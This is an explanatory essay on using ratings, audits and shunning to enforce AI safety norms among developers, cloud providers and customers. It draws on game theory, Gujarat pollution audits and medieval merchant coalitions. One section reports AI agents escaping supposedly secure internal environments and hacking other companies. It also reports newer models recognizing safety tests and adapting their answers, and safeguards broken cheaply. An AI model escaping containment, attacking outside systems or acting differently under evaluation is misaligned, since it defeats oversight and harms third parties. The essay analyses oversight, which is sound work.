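In one model, developers make safe or unsafe products, and users decide whether to adopt them. Each adoption brings the developer a benefit *a*, and making the product safe costs the developer *c*. Users can adopt everything, adopt nothing, follow free reports that are no better than a coin toss, or pay for reports that correctly identify a developer as safe or unsafe with probability *q*.

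Suppose all users pay for the reports and adopt only what these recommend. A safe developer then earns *qa* − *c* on average, and an unsafe one earns (1 − *q*)*a*. Safety pays if

(2*q* − 1)*a* > *c*.

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues usually set the benefit of adoption, *a*, at 0.4 and the cost of safety, *c*, at 0.1, so the reports have to be right more than 62.5% of the time. If the cost of safety were half the benefit of adoption, the reports would have to be right more than 75% of the time.

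If only some users follow the paid reports, the left side of the inequality is multiplied by the fraction who do. If the reports are right 90% of the time, at least 31% of users have to follow them for it to hold.

The model assumes that raters judge safe and unsafe developers equally accurately, but violators have a reason to hide what they did. If raters correctly rate a share *q*₁ of safe developers and a share *q*₂ of unsafe ones, the condition becomes (*q*₁ + *q*₂ − 1)*a* > *c*. With the same *a* and *c*, raters who never condemned a safe developer would have to catch just over 25% of violations. If they wrongly condemned 10% of safe developers, they would have to catch just over 35%. For violations that outsiders never detect, *q*₂ is zero, and ratings cannot make safety worthwhile for the developer.

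### Who pays for the ratings

Ratings become less useful to the users who buy them as more developers behave safely. In one of the model's examples, a user gains 0.4 from a safe product, loses 0.8 from an unsafe one and pays 0.05 for a report that is right 90% of the time. If every developer is safe, a user who adopts everything earns 0.4 per product. A user who relies on reports earns an average of only 0.31, because they pay for each report and wrongly reject one safe product in ten.

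With these numbers, reports are worth buying only if between about 30% and 88% of developers are safe. Users do better to adopt everything above that range and to avoid AI altogether below it.

The result is a cycle in which reports make developers safer, users stop buying reports, developers cut back on safety, and the harm makes reports worth buying again. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting mixes of strategies. In 38.6% of them, the population ended up in a state where every developer was unsafe and no user adopted anything. In simulations of smaller populations, where players occasionally tried new strategies at random, safety could recover from that state.

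The model covers only harm to the user. A bank that buys a chatbot would suffer almost none of the harm if the developer's next AI model helped someone make a biological weapon, so it would have little reason to pay for a report on that risk. Secondary shunning could give the bank a reason, because if it loses standing for dealing with violators, it needs to know who they are.

Even then, each bank would prefer that others pay the rater. *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2016) studies this problem in a donation game where everyone uses the same ratings. Some players help the good, refuse the bad and pay a fee *k* towards the ratings. Others behave identically but don't pay. The non-payers are always better off by exactly *k*, whatever the assessment rule, so the payers disappear and the rating system collapses.

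Their solution is to collect the fee before each round and have players refuse help to anyone who has not paid, however well that person treats others. Under Stern Judging or Simple Standing, a population of payers can then resist small numbers of non-payers if

((1 − *e*)/(1 + *e*)) × (*b* − *c*) > *k*,

where *e* is the probability that an attempt to help fails and *c* is again the cost of helping. With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and *e* = 0.02, players would support a fee of up to about 1.9. However, Sasaki and colleagues note that players who pay the fee but still help non-payers can gradually spread, because while everyone pays, nothing distinguishes them from the rest.

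The main AI safety ratings avoid the problem because they are free. Nonprofits and universities produce them, often with volunteer experts, so the raters' income doesn't fall when customers stop reading. But that income also doesn't grow with the amount of checking that shunning would require.

### Who grades developers now

The broadest rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute publishes twice a year. The July 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The indicators include tests for dangerous abilities, watermarking, whistleblower protection and positions on new laws.

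The institute's staff collected public evidence up to June 3 and sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five of them answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six areas. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

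An average like this is poorly suited to punishing a particular violation. Anthropic scored 2.66 overall, with a C+ (worth about 2.3 points) in risk assessment. If it had done no risk assessments and got an F there, its overall score would have fallen to about 2.28, the same as second-placed OpenAI's. A shunning system would need a separate verdict on whether a company had broken the norm.

Cooperating with the rater also counts in a company's favor, because answering the institute's survey is one of the 37 indicators. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in half a year, but during that time it stopped answering the survey and the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use. Its lower rank therefore does not necessarily mean that it became less careful.

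*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades only safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will handle catastrophic risks. The researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how companies manage AI risk. They scored 12 frameworks from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so a company that disagrees can point to the exact line.

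The scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best commitment any company had made on each criterion would score 51%. Firm promises earned more than phrases such as "may consider." But because the scores are based on promises, a company can score well while doing little of what it promised, or badly while doing more. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results, but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them.

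Rating developers on their promises can also penalize honesty. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. The institute's reviewers criticized this, and a pledge that companies can drop when it becomes inconvenient is worth little. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, views Anthropic's change more favorably, arguing that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company would not follow. A rater that only compares documents would grade a competitor higher for leaving the same unrealistic pledge in place.

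Other raters check whether companies kept their promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned eight commitments from 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored 83%, Apple scored 13%, and the average was 53%. The average for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

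A company could score zero because its security was weak or because it kept its security measures secret, perhaps for good reason. A cloud provider deciding whether to drop the company couldn't tell which from the score. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had met them.

Raters can judge developers most clearly on promises that anyone can check. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues list six that had not done so, including Mistral and Z.ai (listed under its earlier name, Zhipu AI). Raters could hardly disagree about whether a company had published a framework. Such norms suit shunning best, but they mostly concern paperwork.

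No major rating yet scores companies on which AI developers they do business with. Stelling and colleagues score Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia on the companies' own frameworks rather than on which developers they supply. The closest precedent is the Future of Life Institute's new indicator on military use, under which a developer can lose marks for the customers it serves.

### How far the raters agree

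Three of the ratings cover the same five American developers. The third is a scorecard by AI Lab Watch (2025), a site run by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman. The scorecard gives most weight to risk assessment and to preventing models from scheming against their developers. The last column of the table comes from a direct test in FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which measured how much an attacker would have to spend to make a model reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

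| Developer | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Stelling and colleagues, December 2025 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | FAR.AI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 27% | Safeguards held |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 17% | Safeguards held |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | 21% | Broke for under $300 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 5% | Not tested |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | 3% | Broke for under $300 |

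Every rater puts Anthropic first and xAI last, but they agree less about the companies in between. Google DeepMind is well ahead of Meta in two of the ratings and slightly behind it in the third. In FAR.AI's test, Google DeepMind's model did about as badly as xAI's.

Ratings of corporate sustainability are a useful comparison for ratings of AI developers. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance matters. The correlations between pairs of agencies averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 means that two agencies' scores rise and fall together perfectly. Ratings from the two largest credit rating agencies have a correlation above 0.9.

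For the five developers in the table, the same calculation gives 0.94 between the Future of Life Institute and AI Lab Watch, 0.87 between the institute and Stelling et al., and 0.72 between Stelling et al. and AI Lab Watch. The average is 0.84, which is closer to the figure for credit ratings than to the one for sustainability ratings.

That figure is probably too high. It covers only five companies, and including one that everyone rates highly and one that everyone rates poorly raises the correlation. The raters also don't work independently, since the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for safety frameworks, and AI Lab Watch's records of safety research.

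Agreement between raters is evidence of accuracy only if they make mistakes independently. Two independent raters who are each right 90% of the time would give the same pass-or-fail verdict 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If both rely on the same misleading company report, they will give the same wrong verdict.

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also measured why the sustainability rating agencies disagreed. About 38% of the divergence came from covering different topics, 6% from weighting them differently, and 56% from measuring the same topic in different ways. Stelling and colleagues attribute their disagreement with other AI raters to coverage, since they consider only written commitments while others include research and reports on individual models. An industry that agreed on one precise norm, such as testing before release, could remove disagreement over coverage. Raters would still have to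 decide what counts as an adequate test, and measurement questions of that kind caused more than half of the divergence in sustainability ratings.

Credit agencies also have the advantage that borrowers either repay or default. An agency that keeps giving good grades to companies that default will lose credibility. AI raters rarely get such clear feedback, because a developer can skip its tests for years without an accident, and a careful developer can still have one.

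Disagreement matters most for companies near the line between good and bad. Customers could easily agree to shun xAI based on these ratings, but they might split over Google DeepMind. An even split would leave a cloud provider with no reputational reason to act.

### What outsiders miss

All these ratings depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It doesn't grade how much companies spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely publish this. Disclosure is also getting worse. Companies averaged 40 out of 100 in a 2025 transparency index, significantly lower than the year before, according to Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025).

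The largest gap in ratings concerns models that developers use internally before release, or never release. Outsiders can't test these models and may not know they exist. A norm that requires testing before release also doesn't protect against a dangerous model that a company's staff are already using. The Future of Life Institute advises OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before a model is widely used inside the company.

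*OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from internal environments that were supposed to be secure, then hacked into other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These failures had outside victims who could notice and complain. If the agents had done similar damage only to their own developer's systems, raters would have depended on the developer to tell them.

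California now requires large developers to publish frameworks that cover internal use, with fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. Raters can check whether developers follow these frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation remains legally unclear. According to Hiscott and colleagues, the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most capable models in August 2026 but did not publish it. Raters therefore can't use it as a standard.

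Even developers may miss some of their models' behavior. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute warned that the monitoring of AI models was advancing too slowly compared with the models, according to the *AI safety* page of the news site AIAIAI.FYI.

Safety tests can miss dangerous behavior too. AIAIAI.FYI reported in the same month that OpenAI has found its newer models increasingly recognize such tests and adapt their answers. A developer could run every test that the norm requires, report the results honestly and still get a good grade for a dangerous model. Such mistaken grades would lower *q*₂ in the earlier formula.

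### What auditors would need

Independent auditors could check some of what companies keep private. Without them, as Stelling and colleagues point out, outsiders can't tell whether a company's documents understate or overstate the quality of its practices. Few companies have done much to arrange such audits, and seven of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied didn't mention even internal ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for external review of its risk reports, with sections on how to select reviewers and what access they get.

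An auditor's access to a model determines which violations they can find. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the model questions and read its answers, much as FAR.AI did. White-box access includes the model's weights and internal activity, so the auditor can look for abilities or motives that don't appear in its answers. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the company built and used the model, such as code, training data and internal test results.

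An auditor would mainly need this last kind of access to discover that a developer had skipped its tests. It could compare the dates on test records with the dates when staff and customers first used the model. A concealed model would be harder to find, because the developer could leave it out of the records. A cloud provider's bills would show how much computing power the developer had used, and the auditor could ask what it had used it for. But a provider that expected to lose a large customer or its own good rating would have a reason not to volunteer those bills.

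A company can also behave well just for the week of an inspection. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, ranging from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The higher levels require deep access to confidential information, so companies would have to trust auditors with trade secrets, and auditors would need security good enough to protect model weights from theft.

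An auditor with that access would not have to inspect every release. Suppose it picks releases at random, rates those it inspects without error and leaves the others with a good rating, and every customer acts on the ratings. If safety tests cost a quarter of what the developer gains from adoption, inspecting just over one release in four would make testing more profitable than skipping it. If the tests cost three quarters of that gain, the auditor would have to inspect more than three in four.

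## Collusion among developers, customers and raters

Random inspections protect a safety norm only if the auditor reports honestly and other companies act on the report. A violator could try to avoid being shunned by dealing secretly with companies that should be shunning it, colluding with its rater or creating false ratings. It could also do business with other companies that have bad ratings.

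### Secret deals with a shunned developer

A developer cut off by its suppliers would pay a lot for a secret exception, perhaps through a reseller. If exclusion costs it 5 units a month and has a year to run, it could offer up to 60 units to a supplier whose secret sales would prevent the whole loss. With one month left, it would offer at most 5. Shorter exclusions therefore reduce the bribes a developer would be willing to offer, but they also deter violations less.

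Ali and Miller give a less obvious reason to keep exclusion short, which is that permanent ostracism discourages victims from reporting violations. In their main example, Ann, Bob and Carol work together in pairs that meet at random times. At each meeting, each partner chooses an effort *a*, which lowers their own payoff by *a*² and raises the other's by *a* + *a*². If both work, each gains *a*. Someone who shirks while the other works gains *a* + *a*². Carol can't see what happens between Ann and Bob, and people can hide evidence but can't fake it.

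Suppose each pair's future meetings are together worth as much as one meeting today. If Ann and Bob each exert effort *a* and only Bob punishes Ann for cheating him, she gains *a*² by cheating and loses *a*, so they can sustain an effort of at most 1. If Carol always found out and also shunned Ann forever, Ann would lose 2*a*, and she and Bob could sustain an effort of up to 2.

But Carol learns that Ann has cheated Bob only if Bob tells her. Suppose everyone is working at an effort of 1.25 when Ann cheats him. If Bob tells Carol, they both shun Ann and can then sustain an effort of only 1 with each other. Bob expects a payoff of 1 from this meeting with Carol and 1 from later ones, or 2 in total. If he says nothing, Carol works at 1.25, and he can cheat her and gain 1.25 + 1.25², or about 2.8. He therefore does better to keep quiet. The same is true at any effort above 1, so permanent ostracism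 supports no more cooperation than each pair could sustain on its own.

Bob has less reason to treat Carol well once Ann has gone for good, because he will never work with Ann again. If Ann will eventually return, he wants to be in good standing when she does. At an effort of 1.1, cheating Carol brings Bob 2.31 now, while telling her the truth and continuing to work with her brings 2.2. The prospect of working with Ann again can make up this small difference, provided it also outweighs what Bob would earn after being forgiven himself.

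Ali and Miller prove that temporary ostracism can support more cooperation than permanent ostracism if

*r* < 2λ(*n* − 3),

where *n* is the number of people, λ is how often each pair meets and *r* is the rate at which they discount the future. This requires at least four people. In the example λ equals *r*, so four would be enough. Each person's exclusion also has to end at a separate, random time. If everyone returned together, Bob could cheat Carol without missing any of his future with Ann.

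A cloud provider that discovers a developer has given it a falsified safety report is in a position similar to Bob's. If the penalty were permanent expulsion, a provider that reported the developer would lose a large customer and one of its own reasons to keep its promises. A six-month exclusion would preserve both.

The length of an exclusion should probably not depend on a vote. In an experiment on temporary exclusion, Solda (2018) found that longer exclusions made people cooperate more after they returned, but only when the group had not chosen the length. Quicker returns also limited retaliation. A rater could publish a fixed schedule of exclusion lengths in advance, although competition law may limit how far companies can agree to follow it.

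Public records offer another solution. Ali and Miller note that permanent ostracism works again if everyone knows when partners meet and the partners can prove what happened. Refusing to show the evidence then looks like an admission of guilt. A public register of cloud contracts could have this effect, but only if auditors could also check what the provider supplied. Otherwise, both sides could claim that they had kept the norm.

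### Raters who depend on the companies they rate

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor each year to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied 473 of these plants over two years in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But the plants chose and paid them. The average audit price was about 24,000 rupees, well below the cost of taking the required measurements, which suggests that many auditors didn't take them all.

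The researchers left a randomly chosen half of the plants under the old system and made four changes for the others:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

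Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but 59% exceeded it in repeat measurements. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting better auditors. Plants responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

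As noted earlier, Stern Judging with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1 remains stable until about 62% of violations pass as compliance. A rough calculation from the results of Duflo and colleagues suggests that 65% of violating readings passed under the old system and 14% under the new one. If AI auditors performed like Gujarat's, changing how they are paid and assigned could determine whether the norm survives.

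The plants also had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of them in the year before the experiment. More accurate ratings of AI developers would achieve less if suppliers ignored the ratings.

Duflo and colleagues made all the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. But they argue that repeat checks alone would do little if plants could still choose lenient auditors. Suppose an honest bad report would cost an evaluator future business worth *A*, exposure for a dishonest one would cost it *R*, and a share *s* of reports are checked. Honesty pays only if

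*sR* > *A*.

If 20% of reports are checked, the evaluator's reputation must be worth more than five times the business at risk, *A*. Random assignment and central payment make *A* very small, so even occasional checks can be enough.

Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest, because the companies that issue debt often pay for its ratings. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that within one agency, the team that monitored ratings of complex debt securities judged them more accurately than the team with closer ties to the business side.

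A company can also shop for a good rating without corrupting anyone. If each evaluator catches a violation 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a violator has a 10% chance of passing one evaluation. If it can commission five and publish only the best, it has a 41% chance of passing at least one. Developers could prevent this by registering every evaluation before it starts and agreeing to publish the result. A 2008 agreement with New York's attorney general required credit rating agencies to charge for their ratings upfront, so they earned a fee even if the issuer disliked the rating.

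Evaluators of AI models need access as well as money. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who can examine their models and how, and that researchers who probe the models risk losing access or facing legal threats. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that evaluators may soften their findings if they depend on a developer for future work.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would work inside the company. OpenAI chose them, and some of the assignments are short. Transluce agreed to six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working there for four months. Evaluators who hope to be invited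 back have a reason to avoid upsetting OpenAI.

The agreements offer some protection. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo can say so, which at least warns readers of gaps in the evidence. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the program fell far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

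An evaluator can depend financially on AI developers' success even when nobody pays for a particular evaluation. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations from their personal holdings. A fall in either company's value could reduce what these donors can give. Transluce publishes the figures, so readers can take them into account. It had done no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy.

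In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, proposed minimum conditions for evaluators' independence. Under *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, developers should not own or govern the organizations that evaluate them, have other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on the findings. Goodfire may not meet the condition on other business, since Mowshowitz thinks its role at OpenAI looks a lot like contract work.

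The Forum also has a more detailed standard called AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He adds that the standard can't prevent the promise of future access from influencing an evaluation, and that it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, he describes a revolving door between evaluators, AI companies and charities linked to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good and with catastrophic AI risk.

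Some critics have attacked evaluators for these links to effective altruism, as Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. A developer with a bad rating could use such attacks to persuade its provider's customers that the rater is biased.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on selling other services to audited companies, and waiting periods before staff move between auditors and the companies they audit. These rules would help, but they resemble the safeguards that failed in Gujarat. A system closer to the experiment would have an independent body assign evaluators to developers at random, pay the evaluators from a common fund, and ask a second evaluator to repeat one test in five on a saved copy of the same model. Suppliers could shun any developer that refused its assigned evaluator.

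This would be harder than in Gujarat, where around 40 audit firms took standard measurements. Few organizations can evaluate the most advanced models, and they have different specialties, so one that tests models' hacking abilities can't simply replace one that studies deception.

Developers can also test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's o3 came out better aligned than one of Anthropic's Claude models, so such tests need not favor the tester's own products. But if the arrangement continues, each developer could overlook the other's violations and expect the same in return. They would then be trading good ratings like favors in the donation game, and reciprocity would protect violations instead of preventing them. Developers could make this harder by testing in a circle, with A testing B, B testing C and C testing A, although all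 three could still collude.

### False accusations and fake identities

A rival could hurt a careful developer by accusing it falsely, and secondary shunning would make this more tempting because the accusation would also put pressure on the developer's suppliers. A rater could require accusers to pay a deposit that they lose if the accusation proves false. Suppose a false accusation has a 10% chance of succeeding and success is worth 18 to the accuser, for an average gain of 1.8. If the accuser lost its deposit in the other 90% of cases, any deposit above 2 would make lying unprofitable. But the deposit might silence an honest employee who knew about a violation and couldn't prove it.

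Violators can also invent supporters by creating fake identities, called Sybils. A reputation system is sybilproof if nobody can improve their standing this way. It is symmetric if scores depend only on the pattern of ratings, not on who the parties are. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric reputation function is sybilproof, setting aside trivial ones such as a function that gives everyone the same score.

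A violator could invent a copy of every company in the industry and make the copies rate each other exactly as the real companies do. One copy would then have the same position in its network as the best-rated real company has in the original. A symmetric function would give both the same score, so the violator would control an identity with the highest score.

An asymmetric system avoids this by starting from parties that the rater already trusts. A common design, which Traupman also discusses, uses maximum flow. Each party can pass only a limited amount of trust to another, and a party's score is the most trust that can reach it from the starting parties. If real companies can pass a total of only 2 units of trust to the violator and its fake companies, none of the fakes can score above 2, however highly they rate each other.

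However, *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) shows that many fake identities can still profit together. Fifty of them could each score 2, and if that were enough to get a contract, the violator could get fifty. A rater could prevent this by applying the limit of 2 to their combined score.

Asymmetric systems bring back the problem of disagreement, because a bank and an insurer that start from different trusted parties may rate the same developer differently. To avoid this, everyone would have to use the same starting list, and whoever wrote that list would have considerable power.

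*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2016) proposes a protocol that limits how much harm each malicious or incompetent user can do. This protection applies to every group of honest users at once, even if the groups have incompatible preferences. It would protect careful companies from bad partners, but it would not make a group with weaker safety standards adopt stricter ones.

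A well-known AI developer could create a small company with a clean record to rent computing power, or use AI agents to post false reviews. Either would be easier than inventing a company as prominent as Amazon to vouch for it. A rater could respond by checking who owns new companies and withholding good ratings until they have a track record. Entry fees would also make fake identities more expensive, but they would have to be low enough for real companies to afford.

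### When violators can do without everyone else

A violator doesn't need fake partners if enough real companies will deal with it. Companies that have lost their good ratings could trade with each other as a bloc, much as sanctioned states do. Let *x* be the bloc's share of supplier capacity and *y* its share of customer spending. Suppose that companies outside the bloc deal only with each other, and that a developer with access to everyone would earn a profit of *V* before paying *c* for safety measures.

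A developer needs both computing power and customers. If it can reach only some of each, assume that it earns *V* times the smaller of the two shares. Inside the bloc it earns *V* × min(*x*, *y*). Outside, it can reach shares of 1 − *x* and 1 − *y*, so after paying for safety it earns *V* × (1 − max(*x*, *y*)) − *c*. The bloc is self-sufficient when developers earn more by staying in it than by returning to the norm. Since min(*x*, *y*) + max(*x*, *y*) = *x* + *y*, this happens when

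*x* + *y* > 1 − *c*/*V*.

If safety costs a quarter of *V*, a bloc's shares of suppliers and customers have to add up to more than 75%. A bloc with 20% of suppliers and 50% of customers is too small, because a developer earns 0.2*V* inside it and would earn 0.25*V* outside.

Secondary shunning can push such a bloc over the threshold, because every supplier that loses its good rating has more reason to join. If raters mark down a cloud provider with another 10% of capacity and it joins the bloc, developers there earn 0.3*V* and no longer want to leave. Since a few companies own most of the world's AI computing power, one markdown could be enough.

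Competition could make an even smaller bloc self-sufficient, because its members would share their suppliers and customers with fewer rivals. Let *z* be the bloc's share of developers and *V* the average developer's profit if everyone traded together. A developer then earns *V* × min(*x*, *y*)/*z* inside the bloc and *V* × (1 − max(*x*, *y*))/(1 − *z*) − *c* outside. A bloc with 20% of developers, 15% of suppliers and 30% of customers could hold together, since each developer would earn more inside (0.75*V*) than outside (about 0.63*V*).

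Expelling a company can also hurt those that remain. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1989) point out in *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* that the threat of expulsion is less believable if a group would rather not shrink, although they show that ostracism can still promote cooperation. In AI, the threat would be least believable against the largest cloud providers, because their customers would have the most trouble replacing them.

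Making it easier for violators to return would help keep a bloc from becoming self-sufficient. In the simpler model without competition, any penalty for returning adds to *c*. A penalty worth a fifth of *V* would lower the bloc's threshold from 75% to 55%, so a rater that penalized readmission heavily could give violators a reason to stay away.

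## Trade associations that forbid dealing with defaulters

Merchants excluded cheats, and sometimes readmitted them, centuries before economists modeled either practice. The evidence is unusually good for Jewish merchants in the eleventh-century Mediterranean, diamond dealers, and the cotton trade, which has an explicit rule against dealing with defaulters.

### Why Maghribi merchants avoided known cheats

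The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants who traded across the Muslim Mediterranean. To avoid long and dangerous voyages, a merchant in Egypt could send goods to an agent in Tunisia or Sicily, who might steal them or lie about the price. Historians know about these dealings mainly from letters found in a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo.

Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, developed an account he first published in 1989. He argued that agents stayed honest because they expected that if they cheated one Maghribi merchant, none of the others would hire them. Merchants who had lost nothing still had a selfish reason to refuse, because a known cheat had to be paid more to stay honest.

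Harbord (2006), in *Enforcing cooperation among medieval merchants*, sets out the model in symbols. An employed agent can stay honest and earn a wage *W*, or cheat once, take α and never work for these merchants again. Honest agents sometimes lose their jobs too, with probability τ per period, for instance when trade moves to another port. An honest agent who is out of work finds a new job with probability *h* each period, and a known cheat never does. If agents earn nothing while out of work and value next period's income at δ times today's, the lowest wage that keeps an agent honest is

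*W* = α × (1 − δ(1 − τ) − δτ*H*), where *H* = *h*/(1 − δ(1 − *h*)).

Suppose cheating brings 10, δ is 0.9, τ is 0.2 and *h* is 0.5. A wage of about 1.2 per period is then enough to keep an agent with a clean record honest. For a known cheat, *h* is zero and the required wage rises to 2.8, because he has no future with other merchants to protect. All merchants therefore prefer to hire someone else, whatever they think of the original offense.

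Traders in Greif's model need only primary shunning, so nobody punishes merchants who hire cheats. But if traders expect only the victim and his friends to avoid a cheat, uninvolved merchants have no reason to avoid him. Greif believes that the merchants of twelfth-century Genoa had this expectation and relied more on courts.

Harbord points out that if merchants can observe only their own agents, a merchant who has just been cheated gains nothing by replacing the agent, so even a small cost of finding a new one will make him keep the old one. Agents who foresee this will cheat. The threat of replacement also fails once too few honest agents are left for the merchants who need them.

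Harbord's solution follows the Maghribi traders' practice of excluding an accused agent only until he compensated the victim. The compensation must be at least as large as the gain from cheating but smaller than the agent's loss from permanent exclusion, so that he prefers to pay. The prospect of compensation also tempts merchants to make false accusations. Harbord suggests that another Maghribi custom may have discouraged this by leaving traders free to cheat a merchant who had himself been accused of cheating.

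### The dispute over the Maghribi evidence

In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* (2012), Edwards and Ogilvie rejected Greif's history, arguing that none of his examples showed a coalition that collectively boycotted cheats. In their view, some of the traders belonged to a loose network of trusted associates with no clear membership, and traders also used courts to enforce agreements with agents, much as European merchants did.

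Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, defends his examples one by one. The example closest to secondary shunning concerns Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem accused of embezzling another Maghribi's money. Edwards and Ogilvie read a translated letter as saying that he was accused in a court of law. Greif replies that the original word, *majlis*, means any hall or place where people gather. He also cites the historian Jessica Goldberg's conclusion that Abūn knew other merchants were ashamed even to be seen reading his letters. According to Goldberg, Abūn cleared his name but had little success keeping or extending his network afterwards, so a false accusation could do lasting harm.

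In another case, from around 1040, a merchant in Fustat accused his Tunisian agent, Yaḥyā ben Mūsā, of keeping the revenue from a sale. The merchant appealed to the court several times without getting his money, then threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west" what Yaḥyā had done. Meanwhile, people who owed Yaḥyā money withheld it. Edwards and Ogilvie think these debts belonged to his father's estate and were unrelated to his work as an agent. Either way, the people who turned against him kept money they owed, so joining in was much easier for them than it would be for a cloud provider that has to give up a customer.

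In all the secondary sources that his critics cite, Greif counts only four disputes with agents that went to Jewish courts and none that went to Muslim courts. Edwards and Ogilvie answer that the surviving documents are too selective to show how much the traders relied on courts. In his own summary of the exchange, *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, Greif notes that in 2008 his critics called the legal system the main means of enforcement, but that they had dropped this claim by 2012.

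Despite the tone of their dispute, both sides now accept that the traders used reputation as well as courts. Greif adds that courts helped reputation work by defining cheating and making it public. The letters are therefore good evidence that merchants reacted to how an agent had treated others, but weak evidence that a community can do without courts.

Bernstein studied more than 200 of the letters for *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks* (2019) and is more optimistic about private enforcement. She describes tight clusters of traders joined by a few bridges, through which news of a trader's conduct could travel far even if most traders did not know each other.

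### Diamond dealers

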